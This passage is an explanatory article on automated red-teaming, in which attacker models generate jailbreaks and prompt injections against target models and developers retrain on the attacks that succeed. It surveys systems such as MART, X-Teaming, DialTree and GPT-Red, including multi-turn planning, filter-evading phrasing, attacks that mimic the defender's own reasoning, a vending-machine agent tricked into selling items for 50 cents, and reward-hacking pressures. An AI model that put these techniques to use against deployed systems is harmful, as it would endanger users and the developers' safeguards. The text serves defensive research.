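# Automated red-teaming at scale: mass-producing attacks on AI models and retraining on the ones that work

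## Automated red-teaming and the retraining loop

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, so that the owner learns about its failures before other people do. With a language model the attack consists of text: a tester writes messages meant to draw out something that the developer trained the model not to produce, and notes which ones work. In automated red-teaming another language model writes those messages. This is the attacker model, and the model it attacks is the target model. Developers now also train on the attacks that succeed, which turns testing into a loop. One pass has six steps:

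1. Choose a goal. The developer names a behaviour that the target should never show, such as explaining how to make a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger.
2. Generate a conversation. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and the attacker adapts its next message to that reply.
3. Judge it. A judge, which can be another model or an ordinary program, decides whether the attack succeeded and how bad the result was.
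4. Select. The developer keeps the conversations worth training on, usually a small share, and discards the rest.
5. Retrain. The kept conversations become training examples that pair the attack with a better response.
6. Test again. The attacker goes back to work on the repaired target.

Attack goals can come from existing lists or from a model. *MTSA* (2025), a method for training models against attacks that run over several messages, starts with 3,740 harmful requests from five public datasets and keeps 2,073. In November 2024, OpenAI described a setup in which one model generates the goals and another, trained separately, writes attacks to achieve them.

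After retraining, developers need to test a model on more than old attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest attacker models. Replaying old jailbreaks can show that they still fail, but little else, because a model may learn to recognise particular attacks without becoming harder to attack in general. To measure that broader resistance, developers need held-out attacks, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

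### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. The user is the adversary, and often disguises the request as fiction or splits it into innocent-looking steps. Most jailbreaks work for only some forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak works for many without being redesigned for each, so a single discovery can give access to a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

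A prompt injection makes a model break higher-priority instructions. Developers rank the text a model receives. Their own instructions come first, then the user's, and material the model merely reads, such as a web page, should carry no authority. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct from indirect injections in *GPT-Red*. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, for example to make a company's chatbot reveal a code the company told it to keep secret. In an indirect injection, somebody else hides the attack in an email, a document or a search result, and the model comes across it while working for an innocent user.

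The two also differ in how easily a judge can score them. A program can check whether the secret code appeared in the reply. It is harder to judge how much an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner. Wallace and colleagues score jailbreaks with rubrics that measure how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

Attack success rate, the usual measure, can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker reaches within a fixed number of attempts. Readers easily confuse the two. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same target would score 1% on the first measure and 87% on the second, so a rate means very little unless it is clear which measure was used. Published figures differ in this way. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic, the developer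 of the Claude models, reports success over campaigns of 200 attempts in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Retraining the model or its guards

Developers can repair the target model or the safeguard classifiers around it. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads the user's input, the target's output or the target's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and can block a response. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as layers, with trained refusals in the model and system-level classifiers. It used universal jailbreaks from automated red-teaming to widen what the classifiers for GPT-5.6 catch.

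Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. For example, *MUSE* (2025), a research method that explores many branches of a conversation, builds training examples with three parts: the conversation up to the critical point, the model's unsafe reply, and a safer reply that the model wrote when asked to reflect on its answer. Training then pushes the model toward the safer reply and away from the unsafe one. *MUSE* uses completed jailbreaks and also turns in the middle of a conversation from which the search often went on to find a failure, so the model is trained on the lead-up to the final request as well as the request itself.

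A model that sees only hostile conversations during safety training can begin to refuse requests that only resemble them, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about murder. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. *TRACE* (2026) counters it by including harmless conversations in the training data. The dataset has 4,000 adversarial conversations covering 300 harmful behaviours, 2,400 ordinary ones, and others built from 600 prompts that touch on a sensitive subject but that a safe model should answer.

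Classifiers need the same balance. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 conference talk, describes a loop in which adversarial agents keep attacking a live classifier. The next round of training includes both confirmed misses and legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if it still catches the harmful prompts and its false alarms stay within a set limit. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, a developer can often replace it without affecting the model's other abilities, which is valuable when a repair is urgent.

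### From generated questions to alternating rounds

The idea of using one language model to attack another goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Working mostly at DeepMind, they tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and used the same underlying model as the attacker. They gave the attacker a one-line prompt requesting a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million distinct questions. They then collected the chatbot's replies and used a smaller model to flag offensive language. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone having to write the questions by hand.

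Perez and colleagues then improved the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had settled on a single theme that worked. Retraining on 18,000 varied failures is very different from retraining on many near-copies, and a success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

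The 2022 work found failures and suggested repairs but did not carry out the retraining. Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta did so in *MART* (2023). They began with about 2,400 hand-written adversarial prompts and a 65-billion-parameter model that had little safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts resembling its earlier successes, and the target answered them. Two reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply, scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that had scored well on both measures.

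*MART* used the successful attacks mainly to train the attacker, and trained the target on its own best answers to the new prompts. In the first round, few of those answers were good enough to keep, so Ge and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompts and trained the target on the better answers that resulted.

After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on the paper's own test set had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, a relative drop of 84.7%. This figure may overstate the improvement, because the safety reward model that produced it had also picked the training data. Human raters found a smaller drop on the same test, from 17.2% to 8.0%, which is a little over half. Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% on one test and barely changed on another.

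Ge and colleagues stopped at round four because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still drew an unsafe answer, and they were running short of failures to train on. The target still had weaknesses, as the human raters' 8% shows, but this attacker was finding fewer of them. The team suggested adding other attack methods or human testers. Later systems use self-play, in which the attacker and the target (usually called the defender) train together, each against the other's current version. OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red was trained this way.

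### Why machines, and why conversations

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic used more than 100 crowdworkers to assemble 42,000 red-teaming prompts for an early Claude, and that Meta involved over 350 people for Llama 2-Chat, gathering prompts in 14 batches over several months. According to SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 underwent about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. That is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

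Retraining requires attack examples in bulk. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives this as a main reason for automation, because human exercises produce valuable attacks but not in the volume or variety that training requires. The range of possible attacks is also growing now that models browse websites, read email and edit code, and MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes human teams struggling to keep up. Language adds further variety. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in the standard test with single English prompts.

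Human testers are still needed because they and automated attackers find different failures. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies in the 2022 study, 37 never appeared in an existing dataset of human-led attacks, so the attacker model found attacks that people had missed. But people wrote far more openly offensive questions than the model did, which tested a different kind of failure. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* describes a system for biological risks in which software writes the opening questions, plays out the conversations and rates them, and experts review the ones that look most serious.

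Red-teaming moved from single prompts to conversations because multi-turn attacks, which adapt each message to the target's last reply, can reach failures that no opening message would. In an early study, Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 dialogues with each of several methods. In the adversarial dialogues, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. Most defences were still tested on single prompts for years afterwards, and *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that existing defences failed once skilled people could continue the conversation. Cisco (2026) found that multi-turn attacks still succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every leading model it tested.

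Multi-turn conversations are another reason red-teamers want so many attacks. If an attacker has three sensible options at each of ten turns, a single goal allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different routes, before counting any variation in the target's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) maps every branch of its conversation trees only to a depth of 11 messages. For conversations 101 messages deep, it has to sample, using 2,500 separate conversations for each model and each harmful prompt. More computing power allows a larger sample but can't cover every possible conversation.

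### How large a run can be

Developers say little about how many conversations they generate, and published accounts usually give computing power or success rates instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Converting that processor time into a number of conversations would require knowing how long each one ran and how large the models were.

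The published counts are much smaller than computing budgets might suggest. In 2025 Anthropic used an agent built on Claude to produce thousands of long test conversations with OpenAI's models, but for an audit, not for retraining. *X-Teaming* (2025) offers a public training set of 30,000 multi-turn jailbreak conversations and describes it as 20 times the size of the previous best resource. No known developer document reports generating tens of millions of multi-turn conversations and keeping a top fraction for retraining. Companies may well do such runs internally, but their size and selection rates are not public.

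An example with invented numbers helps in reasoning about that scale. Suppose a developer runs 20 million conversations, each with ten exchanges of one attacker message and one target reply. In each exchange, the attacker writes 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the target writes 400.

| Illustrative run | Per conversation | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10 | 200 million |
| Attacker tokens written | 1,500 | 30 billion |
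| Target tokens written | 4,000 | 80 billion |
| All tokens written | 5,500 | 110 billion |

The totals exclude the judge and the reprocessing of earlier messages before each new one. A person completing one exchange a minute would need 3.3 million hours to finish the same run. At the 2022 experiment's 3.7% success rate, used here only for illustration, the developer would end up with 740,000 successful conversations, far more than a team could read.

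Researchers and developers disagree about what this scale means for defense. The most hopeful view is that it puts defenders ahead, because they can find and repair failures in bulk before release. Wallace and colleagues, who describe a cycle in which stronger defenders and stronger attackers train each other, write only that they hope to keep pace with more capable adversaries. Another view is that developers don't need to stop every attack in advance if they repair safeguards soon after a new one appears, which is close to the system card's promise to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks. The opposing view, which Perez and colleagues raised as a worry in 2022, is that attackers keep the advantage because they need only one attack to work, while defenders must guard against all of them.

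## How automated attackers are built and trained

The simplest attacker model is an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. At the other extreme, a developer uses as much computing power to train the attacker as for the reinforcement learning stage of a commercial model. The designs in between differ mainly in how much the attacker uses the target's replies, and in whether a successful attack changes the attacker itself or only the rest of the campaign.

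### Prompted attackers

Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues at Meta built the attacker in *FERRET* (2026) without training it. Its instructions describe a policy that the target should not violate and a set of attack strategies, with a few examples. The system logs each conversation opener as a success or a failure and adds samples from that log to the prompt for the next opener. The attacker then extends the conversation to three turns, choosing a strategy for each and sometimes putting part of the attack in an image.

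Of these conversations, 21.7% succeeded against Llama Maverick, 18.7% against GPT-4o and 15.3% against Claude Haiku. When the team stopped each conversation after the first turn, the rate against Llama Maverick fell to 13.7%. An older attacker that held three-turn conversations but kept no log reached 18.1%. So the extra turns raised the success rate by 8 points, and the log raised it by 3.6.

Safety training hinders this approach because most commercial models refuse to write attacks. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. A refusal wastes a turn and makes the target look safer than it is, since no attack reached it. Mehrabi and colleagues avoided the problem by using a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. Owiredu-Ashley instead fine-tuned an open 70-billion-parameter model on 10,724 attack examples,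 which took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

### Repeated tries and guided search

The easiest way to get more successful attacks from a prompted attacker is to run it many times and keep whatever works. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling. The attempts can run in parallel, but the attacker doesn't use the target's responses to earlier attempts to improve later ones.

Wallace and colleagues compared it with a sequential design in which the same attacker could see how each draft had fared before writing the next. The attacker was a prompted helpful-only model, and the target came from the GPT-5 series. They measured the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Both designs improved with more queries, but the sequential attacker did better for the same number of queries. Its lead was clearest at large numbers of queries, the range that matters for retraining.

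*X-Teaming* organises the search around four components:

- The planner writes up to 50 attack plans for a goal, in five batches of ten, and reads the earlier batches so that it doesn't repeat them. Each plan has a persona, a setting, an approach and a route from a neutral topic to the harmful request.
- The attacker turns a plan into messages, one at a time, in the light of the target's replies.
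- The verifier, which is this system's judge, scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).
- The optimizer steps in when the score drops. It rewrites the last message, guided by written feedback from the verifier, and normally has up to four tries to bring the score back up.

If the score stays the same or rises, the conversation moves to the next phase of the plan. If the plan ends with turns remaining, the planner extends it. The attack ends when any reply scores 5.

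In its main tests, *X-Teaming* used ten plans per goal and seven turns per conversation, and reached 98.1% of its goals against DeepSeek V3 and 94.3% against GPT-4o. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it needed 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites to reach 96.2%.

The team also tested the system against a small Llama model that already had some training on multi-turn attacks, varying one setting at a time. With ten plans, seven turns and no optimizer, the system reached 70.7% of its goals. Using forty plans raised that to 97.6%, as did keeping ten plans and allowing two rewrites. Conversation length had the largest effect, with success rates of 19.5% at two turns, 92.7% at eight and 87.8% at ten. The team suggests that very long conversations dilute the context, but all these percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 goals. If that was its size, the drop between eight and ten turns is a difference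 of two goals.

### The conversation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model by raising the probability of whatever it wrote in successful attempts, whereas a log or a search improves one campaign without changing the model. To apply reinforcement learning to conversations, researchers treat the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) sets it out roughly as follows.

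The state sₜ is the conversation so far. The action aₜ is the attacker's next message. The target answers with vₜ, and the new state is the old one with both messages added:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ + vₜ

The attacker can't control the target's reply, because the target is a language model that samples its words, so the same message can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. A judge assigns the reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the target produced the harmful content and 0 if it didn't, and the attacker receives it only when the conversation is over.

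Rewarding the attacker only at the end of a conversation causes two problems, the first of which is assigning credit to individual messages. Suppose an attacker sends five messages, of which the second is a mistake and the fourth gets the target to comply. The attacker receives a single reward of 1, and a simple learning rule applies it to all five messages, so the mistake becomes more likely next time. Likewise, a failed conversation makes a good opening message less likely.

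The other difficulty is that early in training there may be almost nothing to learn from. Many current systems use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same goal and scores each against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

With 4 successes in 16 attempts, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that goal. This happens often. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers on groups of 16 and found that only 39% of the groups carried any signal at the start, rising to 89% by the end. At first, the attacker learns least about the goals where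 the target is strongest.

### Learning from a late verdict

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the credit problem by branching. In its system, DialTree, the attacker writes four candidate messages at each turn and sends them all to the target, and each reply starts its own branch. Branches that share a history and differ in one message allow a fairly clean comparison of that message. Five turns of four options would give 4⁵, or 1,024, conversations per goal, so the system prunes as it goes. It drops messages in the wrong format and conversations that have strayed from the goal, then thins the rest at random to a fixed number.

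DialTree uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as its attacker. The attacker is first trained to imitate 397 example conversations, then trained by reinforcement learning on 500 goals against a frozen target model with 1 billion parameters. The reward is 1 if a guard model, which rates text for harm, scores any of the target's replies above 0.5.

Guo and colleagues then tested the attacker on 12 larger models it had not trained against, allowing one conversation of up to five turns per goal, without branching. It achieved 81.5% of its goals on average, about 44 points more than *X-Teaming* under the same conditions, and 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged the results, so the attacker could not have benefited from quirks of the guard model used in its training. In smaller runs, branching raised the success rate by 9.8 points on average, and removing all the pruning lowered it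 by about 25 points.

Judging conversations only at the end also caused another training problem. The attacker has to use markers to separate its private reasoning from the message it sends. Most early conversations failed, and each failure lowered the probability of everything the attacker had written, including the correct markers. The share of malformed outputs rose from almost nothing to over 70%. Guo and colleagues fixed this by exempting the markers from the penalty when a conversation fails. They did not fully solve the problem of delayed reward. Success rose as they lengthened training conversations from one turn to five but slipped at seven, and they suspect this is because the reward comes too late and too rarely.

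Belaire and colleagues split the job in two. An upper policy reads the conversation and the goal and chooses a guide for the next message, such as a persona or a line of questioning. A lower policy, which never sees the goal, writes the message word by word. Each has a critic, a model that predicts how well things will go from here, so that a move can earn credit before the conversation ends. The upper critic estimates

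harm of the reply − harm of the message + γ × expected value of the next state

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The second term penalises messages that look harmful themselves, which pushes the attacker towards innocent phrasing that is harder for a filter to catch. The third term is what lets the attacker value a harmless-looking move that sets up a later one.

For the lower policy, Belaire and colleagues measure each word's contribution by blanking it out, scoring the message again, and seeing how much the score changes. They also blank out pairs of words, because two words can each carry the hostile meaning, and removing only one would barely change the score.

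Against Llama 3.1 8B, the full hierarchical attacker succeeded within five turns on 75.2% of goals, compared with 31.2% with the lower policy alone and 2.1% with no training. Older methods did much worse when the target could read the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. WildTeaming, for example, fell from 65.0% to 10.3%. Against GPT-5.4-mini with the full history, the hierarchical attacker reached 41.0%. The best of the seven rival methods reached 20.0%, and four of the seven scored 0%.

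All four of these attackers have faced GPT-4o, though with different goals and judges:

| Attacker | Effort behind the figure | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues: prompted, with a log | One conversation of three turns | 18.7% of conversations |
| *X-Teaming*: search with four components | Ten plans of up to seven turns, plus rewrites | 94.3% of goals |
| Guo and colleagues: trained with branching | One conversation of up to five turns | 86% of goals |
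| Belaire and colleagues: trained at two levels | One conversation of up to 30 turns | 55% of goals |

These figures are not a reliable ranking, because results for the same method vary widely between papers. *X-Teaming* reports 94.3% for its own method, but Guo and colleagues measured it at 48% against GPT-4o, and Belaire and colleagues at 17.5%, all with goals from the same benchmark. Comparisons within one paper are more informative, and in both the Guo and Belaire papers, the trained attackers beat the prompted ones by a wide margin.

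### GPT-Red's tools and limits

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) paired each generated goal with its own success criteria, which served as the attacker's reward. By the end of 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red applies this approach at a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

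GPT-Red works much like a human tester, by trial and error. It has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file's location to the tool. The tool inserts the draft where the real attack would go and runs the defender. It can return what the defender did, the probability the defender assigned to each word, and comments from judge models. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again. Because it can write code, it can also test dozens of variants at once, and in one exercise it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. It submits one final attack when it judges a draft good enough or runs out of time.

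In a typical prompt injection task, the rules let GPT-Red change only a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It can't change the user's instruction files or the way the search tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack, and it has a limited number of queries.

These limits need enforcement, because a model trained on reward will exploit any gap in the rules. It could win easily by editing parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach, but this would teach the defender nothing useful. Programs and language models therefore check every submission, for example for its length or whether it fits the format of a real tool response. An invalid attack earns zero reward, however well it worked. Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden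 content and only ask the model to translate or otherwise rework it, since the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

### The self-play loop

During training, GPT-Red and a group of defender models improve together. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The system draws a setting, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
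2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a password to an outside address. GPT-Red also receives the background that a realistic adversary would have.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. The system throws the test runs away.
4. The validity checks run, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
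6. Graders work out the rewards for that setting.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red is usually rewarded if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task. Without that second condition, a defender could score perfectly by abandoning any task that involved reading a web page. In some settings, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the direct injection tasks, a program decides who won and often gives the two sides opposite rewards. In the jailbreak tasks, GPT-Red tries to raise a harmfulness score that the defender tries to lower.

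A loop like this uses up settings quickly, and writing them by hand would bring back the bottleneck that automation was meant to remove. So Wallace and colleagues took them from the tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models for ordinary work. The defender might be researching a question on the web, reading email, calling a company's software or fixing code. At some point the system pauses the task, lets GPT-Red edit one piece of what the defender is about to read, and then resumes. In some settings the attack has to be an image, such as an advertisement on a page or a scanned receipt, which GPT-Red makes with an image generator. The supply of attack settings therefore grows as OpenAI trains its models to do more kinds of work, and the defender always has a real task to complete.

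Early in training, the attacks simply told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later attacks included a class that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the planted text for its own earlier thoughts. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of an attacker against saved versions of its defender. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, including the early ones, so the attacker was gaining new skills without losing old ones.

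### How strong GPT-Red is

OpenAI's main comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers used a replica of a public prompt injection contest from 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

Training explains only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker. With a single attack and no queries, it did about as well as the human attackers, and it did substantially better with access to the query tool. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries. GPT-5.1 was also an easier target than later models because it came out before OpenAI began training its models against GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red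 doesn't consider.

GPT-Red was also tested in two settings closer to real use. The first was a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that sets prices and takes orders over a chat service. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the live machine. It got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had the agent order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. In the second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They did equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

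OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and it used the model's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which resists them far better than earlier models do.

All of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues state in their conclusion that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks. It has also had less training on images, and they plan to extend it. Results from GPT-Red, the largest attacker on record, so far provide little evidence about whether a patient user could talk a model into explaining a weapon over ten messages. Most published evidence on that kind of attack comes from much smaller systems such as DialTree.

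### Collapse onto one style of attack

A trained attacker tends to find one kind of attack that works and then produce little else. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it leaves a developer with mostly near-copies to retrain on. In an early case from 2022, a model trained to write questions put the word "invisible" into 78% of them. OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel ones that fail.

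Tava measured how varied the attacks were in three training runs, in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained alongside a small defender. An encoder mapped each attack to a point, with similar attacks close together. After 24 updates, the average distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its value before training. Over the same period, the share of successful attacks rose from about 4% to about 40%.

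In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the attacker's loss of diversity by running the same training with a defender that learned and with one that stayed frozen. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its diversity against the learning defender and 50% against the frozen one. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. A defender that learns seems to delay the loss of diversity without preventing it.

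The attacks most likely became so similar because the reward counted only success. At the first update, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks in general, and a new attack that resembled an earlier success was about 13 points more likely to succeed than one that didn't. Training on this reward pushes the attacker towards that cluster, and each update makes the next step in the same direction more likely. By the last few updates of the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had therefore mostly given up approaches that still worked about half the time, each of which would have been a weakness worth repairing. Tava ran each condition only once, with small models, so the exact figures may not apply to a system like GPT-Red.

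Developers can reward the attacker for variety, but *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports that attackers earned such rewards by rewording a handful of strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing. Its method keeps a dictionary of the strategies that have worked so far and rewards attacks that fall outside it. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), penalties also caused problems for the developers of an earlier system, AdvGRPO, who found them hard to tune without weakening the attacks.

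*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety in multi-turn jailbreaks, first in strategy and then in content. It achieved 98.8% of the goals in a standard set within ten attempts each, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best rival method. The extra judging cost only about $24 per training run. But the strategies come from a fixed list, so the method can't reward a new strategy that isn't on the list.

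Wallace and colleagues changed the opponents instead. In their early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When there are many defenders with different strengths, no single attack beats them all, so the attacker does better by probing each one for weaknesses. The researchers trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each attack that beat one defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to particular opponents. Since the nine defenders were not learning, the variety of opponents was probably what kept the attacks varied. That would also explain why Tava's single learning defender only delayed the collapse. However, Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by inspection and give no figure comparable to Tava's.

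### Losing the goal in a long conversation

The other common failure appears within a single conversation. Owiredu-Ashley, who calls it attacker drift, noticed it in early trials that ran to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to drop its assigned goal and copy the target's friendly, helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it had stopped attacking and was thanking the target for its insights.

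This attacker probably becomes courteous in long conversations because it was trained only on single, hostile messages. As a conversation goes on, more of the text it reads comes from the target, which is courteous even when it refuses, and a language model continues in the style of what it has just read.

An attacker's drift from its goal distorts results as well as wasting computing power. A judge that sees only a harmless ending will record that the target resisted the attack, when the attack had actually stopped. This distortion grows as conversations get longer, so the target can appear to become safer.

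Owiredu-Ashley reduced the problem by cutting conversations to ten turns and instructing the attacker not to compliment the target or mirror its tone. In the pilot that followed, with 15 conversations against three leading models, the attacker still refused three times to write an attack. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first message, so the pilot provides very little evidence about long attacks.

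The trained attackers have some built-in protection against drifting from their goal. DialTree discards branches that leave the topic, so the attacker doesn't learn from them, but its conversations are short. The hierarchical attacker of Belaire and colleagues gives its upper policy the goal at every turn. It was allowed up to 30 turns, but its successes took about four on average, so its behaviour at turn 25 is largely untested. Owiredu-Ashley favours training attackers on long hostile conversations that keep to their goal throughout, but reports that no public benchmark contains such data.

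## The case that training against scaled attackers pulls defenders ahead

Time usually favors attackers. After a developer releases a model, outsiders probe it for months, and each weakness they find stays useful until someone repairs it. Researchers who train attacker models at scale think a developer that owns the strongest attacker can find most of these weaknesses and train them away before release.

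### How each model strengthens the next

Wallace and colleagues call the process a flywheel. A developer builds the attacker from its best current model, as OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and uses the resulting attacks to train the next model, here GPT-5.6. The new model is harder to attack, and because it reasons and writes code better than the last one, it can also be used to build a better attacker.

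An attacker learns little from a weak defender, so a stronger one helps it improve. If crude attacks always work, they earn full reward, and training doesn't push the attacker to try anything else. In group-based training such as GRPO, a group of attempts that all succeed provides no more training signal than a group that all fail. A robust defender restores the mix of successes and failures that training needs.

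On this view, robustness should grow with computing power, much as other abilities have. The developer also has an advantage over most outsiders because it can attack the model before release, run the attacker against many versions at once, and often see the probability the defender gave to each word. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that outsiders benefit from models made more robust by its attacks without having access to GPT-Red itself.

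Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". They scaled the attacker's search, the attacker's training and the range of settings together, so the results for released models can't show how much each contributed.

### Why a fixed set of attacks leads to overfitting

Developers have mostly trained models on attacks from human red-teamers, prompted language models and real users. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are so small that a model quickly overfits, learning the particular patterns in the collection and staying vulnerable to anyone who changes them.

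Suppose a developer has 5,000 attacks, nearly all of which falsely claim to come from an administrator. The defender could learn to ignore instructions hidden in documents, whoever claims to have written them. It could also learn a simpler rule, to distrust anyone who claims to be an administrator. Either rule would stop nearly all 5,000 attacks, but the simpler one fails as soon as an attacker drops the claim, and training on another 5,000 attacks of the same kind would not fix that.

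A learning attacker can expose the difference. Once the defender adopts the simple rule, attacks that mention an administrator stop earning reward, so the attacker tries others and the rule begins to fail during training. After enough rounds, the defender should do best with a rule based on where instructions come from, regardless of wording. This depends on the attacker continuing to vary its attacks. If it collapses onto one style, as Tava's small attackers did, the defender is again training on near-copies.

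Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training a smaller GPT-5 series model separately against three attackers: a prompted model that never changed, a prompted model that could test drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. On held-out direct prompt injections, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender fixed a weakness, and the attacker then switched to a new approach.

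This experiment is better evidence for the argument than any comparison between released models, because successive releases differ in much more than the attackers they were trained against. But it covers only a smaller model and direct injections. The team also trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. Those attackers became good at beating the defender they had trained against but did worse against others.

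### Attack and defence as a game

Some of the support comes from outside OpenAI. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that defenders will always be behind if finding attacks and fixing the weaknesses they expose are separate stages. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model acts as both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as an attack, answers the attack, and learns from both results. Its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other role.

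Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such training to work. A reward model scores every reply between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful, and any score of 0 or more counts as safe. The theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies at which neither side can do better by changing only its own. At such a point, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The reasoning is short:

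1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0.
2. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker could send only that prompt and bring the average below 0.
3. The attacker would then have gained by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

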